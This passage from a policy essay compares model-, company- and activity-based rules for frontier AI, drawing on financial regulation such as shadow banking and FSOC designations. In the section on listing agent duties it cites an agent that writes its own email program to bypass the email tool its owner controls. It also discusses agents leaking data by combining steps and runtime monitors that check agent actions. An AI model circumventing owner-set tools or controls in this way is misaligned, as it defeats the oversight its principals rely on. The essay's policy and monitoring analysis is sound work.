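Spending is harder to add up when developers move it outside the group or leave it out of the count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could omit substantial parts of their work if the rules let them exclude repeated computations and abandoned lines of development. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company records it for tax. Oddly, because evaluation counts as spending, a developer just below the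 threshold would move closer to it by testing its models more.

Accounting tests also call for caution because they can fail even when it is clear who bears the risk, as happened when notes kept conduits off banks' balance sheets. Legislators writing AI rules could reduce this danger by counting the money a developer commits to joint projects as well as the spending of companies it controls.

### Small developers and large bystanders

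A billion-dollar threshold excludes small developers in order to protect start-ups and save officials' time for frontier companies. A California State Assembly committee added the revenue test to SB 53 for a similar reason, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

The drawback is that a small company has no duties under the rule, even if its system is dangerous. It might have distilled a large model into a cheaper one, or trained a narrow model on dangerous biological data. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of firms had such systems, a separate set of company rules might work, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long.

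Company thresholds can also cover too many companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that they may include large companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because a company's total size doesn't show how much of its business involves AI. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue would exceed almost any revenue threshold. A threshold based on AI spending largely avoids this problem.

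Financial regulators have the same difficulty with large technology companies, whose payment services are a small part of their business but may be a large part of a country's payments. Borio and colleagues suggest that these companies may need to put their financial activities into separate subsidiaries, which supervisors could regulate without imposing financial rules on the rest of the group. Supervisors would also have to keep trouble at the parent from spreading to the subsidiary. An AI laboratory inside a larger group could also become a separate subsidiary, although this would be hard if it shared data, staff and computers with its parent.

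Shadow banking shows the risk of copying banking supervision. Capital requirements are an entity-based rule, and lending moved to companies they did not cover. The new mortgage lenders needed only money and someone to buy their loans. A company that wants to match a frontier AI developer also needs scarce expertise and a lot of computing power, which makes a company rule for AI harder to escape. That barrier weakens if other companies can match the frontier cheaply.

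### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, remove its safeguards and build agents on it. The developer cannot recall the copies, so a rule attached to the company has the most effect before publication. Under the July text of the U.S. House bill, publishing weights can count as a "substantial modification" if it makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. An American law may also have little power over a developer abroad.

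How much open models weaken a rule attached to companies depends on how far they trail the best closed models. If the lag is six months and a large developer discovers in January that its agents can break into a common type of hospital system, people with downloaded models may be able to do the same by July. Disclosing the discovery in January would give hospitals six months to repair their systems. With a three-month lag, they would have until April.

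*Frontier AI Auditing* treats a model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The leading open models, with a six-month lag, would meet that definition. An auditor could examine the company that made them, but could not examine everyone running a copy.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They argue that the rules would still be necessary, because some new dangers will appear first at the frontier, where somebody has to study them. For the capabilities that spread, they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, probably by using frontier models for defence. They think strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and doubt that such limits would work without close international cooperation.

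This is a strong argument for using company rules as an early warning, but a weaker argument that the rules would contain a danger, because a warning helps only if officials and infrastructure owners act on it before the open models catch up.

### How far American proposals have gone

SB 53's revenue test applies only to developers that also meet its model test. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a mixed law like this could be a sensible step towards a full company trigger, though it keeps some of a model trigger's weaknesses.

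In the summer of 2026, federal proposals moved towards measuring company size by spending. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It defined large developers by annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also limited the basic duties to developers with revenue above $50 million, a minimum the state laws do not set.

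Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members of the House, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its July text classifies companies by their AI development spending and revenue over 36 months. A large developer has spent at least $1 billion and had revenue above $50 million, and a very large one has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion. The bill also keeps the 10^26 model test.

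The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to report incidents and publish a report on each frontier model it releases. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Very large developers would have to give a licensed independent organisation access to their records at any time. The commerce secretary could temporarily stop a developer from using a model internally if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

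The examples below compare these triggers for imaginary companies whose figures stay the same for three years.

| Company | AI spending a year | Revenue a year | Largest model trained (FLOP) | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with almost no products | $3 billion | $5 million | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Basic duties | Covered |
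| Growing developer | $700 million | $100 million | 2 × 10^26 | Basic duties | Large-developer duties | Not covered |
| Established developer with efficient models | $5 billion | $10 billion | 6 × 10^25 | No duties | No duties | Covered |
| Builder of agents on other companies' models | $2 billion, all on scaffolds | $4 billion | None | No duties | No duties | Probably not covered |
| Small company with a distilled model | $40 million | $20 million | 6 × 10^24 | No duties | No duties | Not covered |

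Keeping the model test leaves the established developer outside both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. It spends $5 billion a year, but its largest model took less than 10^26 FLOP. Under the July text, officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. Raising them would keep the law from spreading to ordinary companies as computing gets cheaper, but it would not address the growing capability of models below 10^26 FLOP, which already include most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026.

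The bill does account for changes in how a covered developer uses a model. Adding a feature can count as a substantial modification if it requires a new risk assessment, so giving a released model powerful tools might qualify. But the model would first have to be above 10^26 FLOP.

ARI would also keep the 10^26 threshold and add a test based on training spending, set low at $100 million a year. Its regulator would review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. A permanent team would examine each developer's safety practices, as Federal Reserve teams do at the largest banks. Developers would file quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own AI research, so officials would learn about some important internal agents without waiting for a release.

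By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The June draft would have overridden state laws, and for that reason *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called it harmful on balance, though the best federal framework yet proposed. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so its central test would again apply to a model.

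### Gains inside and outside the company

A spending trigger works best when a large developer makes the capability gain itself. The company would stay under the rule whether it gave a model more thinking time, added reasoning training, built a better scaffold or ran a hundred small models together. It would also stay under the rule if it distilled one of its own models into another, because its spending on both would count. For internal agents, a company rule has a clear advantage over duties that begin at release, as long as it also requires reports on internal use.

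A company rule only partly covers cases where a customer increases an AI system's capabilities. It could require Anthropic to check requests from the bookkeeper's OpenClaw agent for dangerous patterns and to restrict access, but it would not cover the invoice skill or the permissions she sets on her laptop.

Borio and colleagues' criterion, though written for finance, helps separate these cases. A security failure at a model developer could disrupt every agent that depends on its model, which is a good reason to regulate the developer. But the retailer's restocking agent can waste money even if the model's developer has done everything right. Stricter supervision of the developer would not make the retailer's manager check the orders in time to cancel them.

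## Would rules attached to activities keep up better?

A rule about purchasing could apply to the retailer's restocking agent regardless of who built the model or how much compute its training used. It might require a person to approve orders before software can spend more than €1,000 a day. Activity-based rules like this can cover what customers add to a model, which rules for models and companies mostly miss. But they work poorly when several actions that look harmless individually cause harm together, and American financial regulators have repeatedly changed their minds about how much to rely on them.

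### Same activity, same regulation

Financial regulators often sum up the case for such rules as "same activity, same risk, same regulation". If a bank and a website make the same loan, the same limits should apply to both, so nobody gains by moving the loan from one to the other. Carstens, Claessens and colleagues (2021) explain in *Regulating big techs in finance* that licensing an activity consistently can in principle minimize regulatory arbitrage.

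Attaching rules to activities requires legislators to define the activity before they know every form it will take. It also requires a regulator with authority over everyone who performs the activity, and a danger that is visible in the activity itself. A limit on mortgages meets these conditions fairly well, because a loan against a house is easy to recognise and the contract shows how large it is.

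Payments are harder to regulate through activity rules alone. Payment companies need a licence in both Europe and the United States, but Carstens and colleagues think legislators wrote the licensing rules with small money-transfer firms in mind. In China, two technology companies together had 94 per cent of the mobile payments market. A payment through one of them looks like any other payment, yet a failure at either company could stop much of the country's shopping. Carstens and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the licences with rules for the companies themselves.

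### The Oversight Council's reversals

The United States has tried putting activities first. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can designate single companies for Federal Reserve supervision, as it did with MetLife, but it can also address a risky activity wherever it occurs. However, Kress, McCoy and Schwarcz (2019), in *Regulating Entities and Activities*, point out that the Council can only recommend that other agencies regulate an activity, and that those agencies may decline.

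In its early years the Council mostly used its power over companies, designating GE Capital and the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife. It used its power over activities once, in 2012, when it proposed reforms for money market funds, the main buyers of the conduits' commercial paper. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those funds, then adopted its own less aggressive version.

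By 2019 none of the four designations remained. That December the Council announced that it would begin with activities and designate companies "only in rare instances", according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023). Existing regulators would have the first chance to deal with any risk. Before designating a company, the Council would compare the costs and benefits and estimate how likely the company was to get into serious trouble.

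The Council dropped all three conditions in November 2023. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) explains that waiting for other regulators would delay the Council's response, and that financial crises are too unpredictable for a useful estimate of costs and benefits. Assessing a company's chance of failure might also start a run on it. The new guidance put designation "on equal footing" with the Council's other powers. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary and the Council's chair, argued that some risks come from activities common to many firms and others from particular companies.

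In March 2026 the Council proposed restoring the 2019 order of work, the cost-benefit analysis and the estimate of a company's chance of distress (Federal Register, 2026). Staff would first look across the financial system for risky products and practices. The Council would then work with the agencies responsible, mostly through "relatively informal actions" such as sharing information. It could also write to an agency about a risk and ask for a written reply by a deadline, but the agency would still decide what to do.

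The proposal would also make it harder to designate a company. The Council would have to find a threat of "severe damage" to the broader economy. The 2023 approach required only a threat of substantial impairment to the financial system's ability to support the economy. The Council would also consider whether regulation that holds back growth is itself a risk to financial stability.

The investment fund industry, which includes possible candidates for designation, welcomed the change through ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). In *Comment to FSOC*, Public Citizen and two other advocacy groups opposed the change because it would make risky firms harder to designate. On 15 July the Council was still working towards a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). The official account of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council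 Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), mentions no decision, so the 2023 guidance appears to remain in force.

These reversals are a poor test because they hardly affected the number of designations. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by the inspectors general of the financial agencies, found that the Council selected no companies for designation between December 2019 and July 2024, a period that includes the first six months under the 2023 guidance. The committee responsible for designations never met in that time, although its charter required it to meet every quarter. The inspectors accepted that other committees had kept monitoring risks. Still, a power that officials must decide to use each time can go unused under either policy. The European Commission's power to designate AI models below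 the compute threshold has the same weakness.

### Why each kind of rule needs the other

Kress and colleagues argue that the Council was wrong to treat the two approaches as substitutes. Their best example is AIG. It had sold credit default swaps, contracts that worked like insurance on mortgage securities, and had to hand over more cash as those securities lost value. It also lent out securities for cash that the borrowers could soon demand back. In 2008 both businesses drained cash at once, and the government had to rescue the company. A regulator responsible for only one of the businesses might have judged its risk tolerable.

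Borio and colleagues give much the same reason for preferring entity-based rules where danger comes from combining activities. Kress and colleagues add that regulators cannot list the dangerous activities in advance. Short-term borrowing alone can take almost any form, because a lawyer can turn the sale or lease of nearly anything into a secured loan. Runs also hit products that are not borrowing, such as shares in money market funds. A list of today's activities would therefore suffer from proxy drift, as a compute threshold does.

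But designating large companies leaves a gap that only an activity-based rule can fill. Suppose a hundred medium-sized funds hold the same bonds and let investors withdraw at any time. No fund is big enough to designate, yet in a panic they would all sell at once. A limit on such withdrawals could apply to every fund, which would also remove the incentive to move business to a lightly regulated firm.

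Kress and colleagues think activity-based rules need a single regulator with authority across the financial system. Pessoa, in the article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, would keep the existing agencies and add activity-based oversight across them, starting with shared data on the links between banks and other firms. Pessoa's plan would be easier to enact, but agencies could share their data and still refuse to act on it.

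A weaker part of the case for designation is the claim that dangerous firms are much easier to identify in advance than dangerous activities. Kress and colleagues make this claim, but they also say that nobody agrees on how to identify such firms and that nobody can forecast which one will set off a crisis. The claim is probably right, since there are few large firms and endless activities, but it doesn't mean regulators can list the dangerous firms accurately.

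### Purposes and actions

Activity-based rules for AI can attach to a system's purpose or to its actions. Most existing ones are use-based, meaning they depend on purpose, like the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Texas considered a similar law, HB 1709, which would have placed duties on the developers and users of AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those about employment, housing and insurance. Critics objected that it covered trivial uses along with serious ones. In 2025 legislators instead passed HB 149, a much narrower law that mainly bans specific intentional abuses.

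The criticism applies to use-based rules generally. A rule for AI in hiring could cover booking the interview room as well as choosing whom to employ. A law can exempt systems that have little influence on the result, as the AI Act does, but then someone has to judge how much influence a system has. Use-based rules can also cover too little. They could miss the retailer's agent, which controls a payment account, because its purpose isn't sensitive.

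An action-based rule would apply when an agent does something outside its own software, such as making a payment, changing a program that people rely on or logging in to an account. It would apply however the provider described the product. If an assistant sold "for general productivity" sends money from an account, it has made a payment, and the bank has a record of it. Relabelling the product, the easiest way to avoid a use-based rule, would therefore be much less useful.

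Some rules on actions already apply to agents. European payment law requires payment companies to check many online payments with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. These companies handle every payment and can refuse it. But the rule is meant to stop thieves from posing as customers. If a retailer has authorised its agent to pay, the payment passes the check even when the agent has ordered 5,000 lamps the retailer doesn't want.

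Rules attached to activities can also cover trivial cases. At a company where AI writes most of the code, a rule about every change to a program would apply to nearly everything the programmers do. Legislators could limit the rule to software that hospitals or power stations already use. For payments, they could set a minimum amount, but an agent can divide one order of €5,000 into ten of €500, so the minimum would have to apply to the total that one owner's agents spend in a day.

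### From a list of actions to a list of duties

*AI Agents Under EU Law* calls for providers to list an agent's actions, which is the closest thing to a general method for basing duties on actions. Because most agents share the same basic design, the paper focuses instead on the field an agent works in, the kinds of action it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect.

A recruitment agent has to meet both the AI Act's high-risk duties and data protection law's limits on automatic decisions. A coding agent that writes and commits code has to meet transparency rules, and the Cyber Resilience Act can apply if the code goes into a product. An accounting agent reads invoices, checks them against orders and triggers payment. The duties the paper finds for it mainly concern the personal data of employees and suppliers. It becomes high-risk only if it also judges whether people are creditworthy.

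The method finds only duties that already exist, as the accounting example shows. The agent can send a company's money to the wrong place, but a provider using the list would find no AI duty that covers payments. To create new duties, legislators would have to attach one to each kind of action. For the retailer's agent, the result might look like this.

| What the agent can do | Possible duty |
|---|---|
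| Read suppliers' prices | None |
| Place an order that the retailer can cancel for one day | A person checks the orders every day |
| Pay a supplier | A daily spending limit that the agent cannot change |
| Connect itself to another account | A person approves the connection first |

Such a list grows when somebody gives the agent another tool, a change that no compute threshold would be triggered by. If the retailer connects the agent to its payroll, the list gains a row that carries new duties.

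The method suits agents with a few narrow tools. If an agent can run any code, the "run code" row on its list could cover almost any action. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that a draft European cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk. Such an agent can also get around the list. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe one that writes its own program for sending email, bypassing the email tool its owner controls.

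The list also leaves out skill. If a better model makes an agent twice as good at breaking into computers, the agent's tools and permissions stay the same, and so do its duties.

### Harm that no single action shows

An agent's actions can be dangerous in combination, as AIG's two businesses were. Many agents read customer databases or send email as part of their work, but an agent that reads a database and then sends an email may be leaking the data. Kaptein and colleagues point out that inspecting either step alone would not reveal this. Ordinary access controls do not help much, because they allow or forbid a type of action regardless of what the agent did before.

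The paper proposes software outside the agent that checks each proposed action against the agent's earlier ones. The software might allow an email in the morning but block it in the afternoon, after the agent has opened confidential files. The same software would monitor all of an organisation's agents. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the software would stop a leak or block useful work.

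Legislators might prefer to require a person's approval for every important action. Kaptein and colleagues value approval but warn that reviewers can face too many requests to judge properly. Suppose a company runs 500 agents and each proposes 20 payments or code changes a day. At one minute each, the 10,000 approvals would take 167 hours, or the full working day of 21 people, most of whom would soon approve requests without properly judging them.

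### Five changes under three kinds of rule

The comparison below applies three kinds of rule to five ways in which AI capability can grow or spread. The model-based rule resembles Europe's, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the Code of Practice. The company rule uses Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion in yearly spending and requires reports on large capability gains and on internal use.

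The activity-based rule combines Europe's high-risk uses with a hypothetical rule for agents that spend money, change software that is in use or log in to accounts. It places duties on whoever runs the agent and on the businesses that carry out the agent's requests, such as payment companies.

| Change | Rule | Does the trigger fire? | Can the regulator see the change? | Can the duty-bearer fix it? |
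|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inference compute at a large developer | Model | Only if the model is above the threshold or designated | Through the developer's reports | Yes |
| More inference compute at a large developer | Company | Yes | Yes, if the developer reports the gain | Yes |
| More inference compute at a large developer | Activity | Only when a covered use or action follows | The action, but not its cause | Partly |
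| A hobbyist's scaffold | Model | Only for the model underneath | Rarely | Partly, by restricting the model |
| A hobbyist's scaffold | Company | Only for the model's developer | Partly, through the developer | Partly, by restricting access |
| A hobbyist's scaffold | Activity | Yes, when someone uses it for a covered action | Where another business handles the action | Partly |
| An internal research agent | Model | Partly, through the Code | Very little before release | Yes |
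| An internal research agent | Company | Yes | Yes, if the developer reports honestly | Yes |
| An internal research agent | Activity | Rarely | No | Yes |
| A mid-sized firm adapting an open-weight model | Model | Rarely for the firm | No | The developer cannot recall the model |
| A mid-sized firm adapting an open-weight model | Company | No | No | Nobody at the firm has a duty |
| A mid-sized firm adapting an open-weight model | Activity | Yes, for a covered use or action | Yes, through registration or inspection | Mostly |
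| Many separately owned agents interacting | Model | Not for the interaction | No | Partly, if they share a model |
| Many separately owned agents interacting | Company | Not for the interaction | Partly, if they share a model | Partly, if they share a model |
| Many separately owned agents interacting | Activity | For each action, but not for the combination | Only where the agents meet | Partly |

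**More inference compute.** Model-based rules cover this change only partly. The Code of Practice names extra inference compute as a reason to evaluate a model again, but its evaluation duties apply only to models with systemic risk. A model below the threshold is exempt unless the Commission designates it. Even for a covered model, the developer judges whether the change matters enough to require a new evaluation.

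The activity-based rule can also take effect too late. If longer thinking lets a model find flaws in hospital software, the rule does nothing until somebody uses that ability, and a criminal who uses it to attack a hospital will ignore any duty to supervise agents. The company rule works better here because the developer can restrict access before an attack.

A hobbyist who writes a scaffold like OpenClaw makes no payments, so the activity-based rule would place its duties on the people who run the software and on their payment companies. Those companies can stop a payment, which a regulator of models could not do. But they may not know that an agent is making the payment, because an agent that controls an ordinary browser can look like a human customer.

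A rule that applied to all payments, whether a person or software made them, would avoid this problem, but it would also put every human customer through checks designed for software. And some actions, such as the bookkeeper's agent using the files on her laptop, involve no business that could refuse them. This is why the last column is marked "partly".

To cover internal research agents, legislators could regulate the activity of using AI to develop AI, wherever it occurs. At the frontier, though, only a handful of companies do this, and the evidence is in their own files. Officials would have to identify those companies and get regular access to their records, so in practice the rule would attach to companies.

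A rule about changes to software in use would mostly not cover such an agent, because the agent works on models that nobody outside the company uses yet. Laws against hacking may apply if the agent breaks into someone else's computer, but OpenAI took 54 days to document the Medicare breach.

Suppose a mid-sized lender with 300 employees downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it using 2 per cent of the original training compute, and uses it to assess loan applicants. The lender is far below both the one-third compute threshold for becoming a model provider and $1 billion in spending. Only the activity-based rule covers it, because credit scoring is a high-risk use from December 2027.

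It is less clear whether the lender can fix a fault, but it seems mostly able to. It can retrain the model or add a human reviewer, though it may be unable to find out why the model misjudges some applicants, since the developer may have published little about the training data. It can also always stop using the model, a decision that neither the developer nor a regulator of large companies can make for every firm with a copy.

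Suppose 1,000 shops each use their own AI agent to order ten boxes a week from the same wholesaler, which has 12,000 in stock. The agents all notice that stock is falling, and each orders 20 boxes to be safe. The wholesaler receives orders for 20,000 boxes and runs out, although every agent stayed within its budget and none of the shops did anything wrong.

Kress and colleagues would expect activity-based rules to work best here, because one rule can apply to everyone who does the same thing. A regulator could, for example, limit how quickly any agent may increase its orders. But someone has to notice the pattern before writing the rule, and no single shop's records show it.

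Within a single bank, the software that Kaptein and colleagues propose could compare what an advisory agent and a trading agent had each learned. Separate shops have no common observer. The best substitute is a place where their agents trade, such as an online wholesale market, which could pause orders the way stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall too fast. If most of the agents used the same model, its developer could also correct the model's tendency to order too much. If each shop used a different model and telephoned its order to the wholesaler, the wholesaler would probably be the first to notice the excessive ordering.
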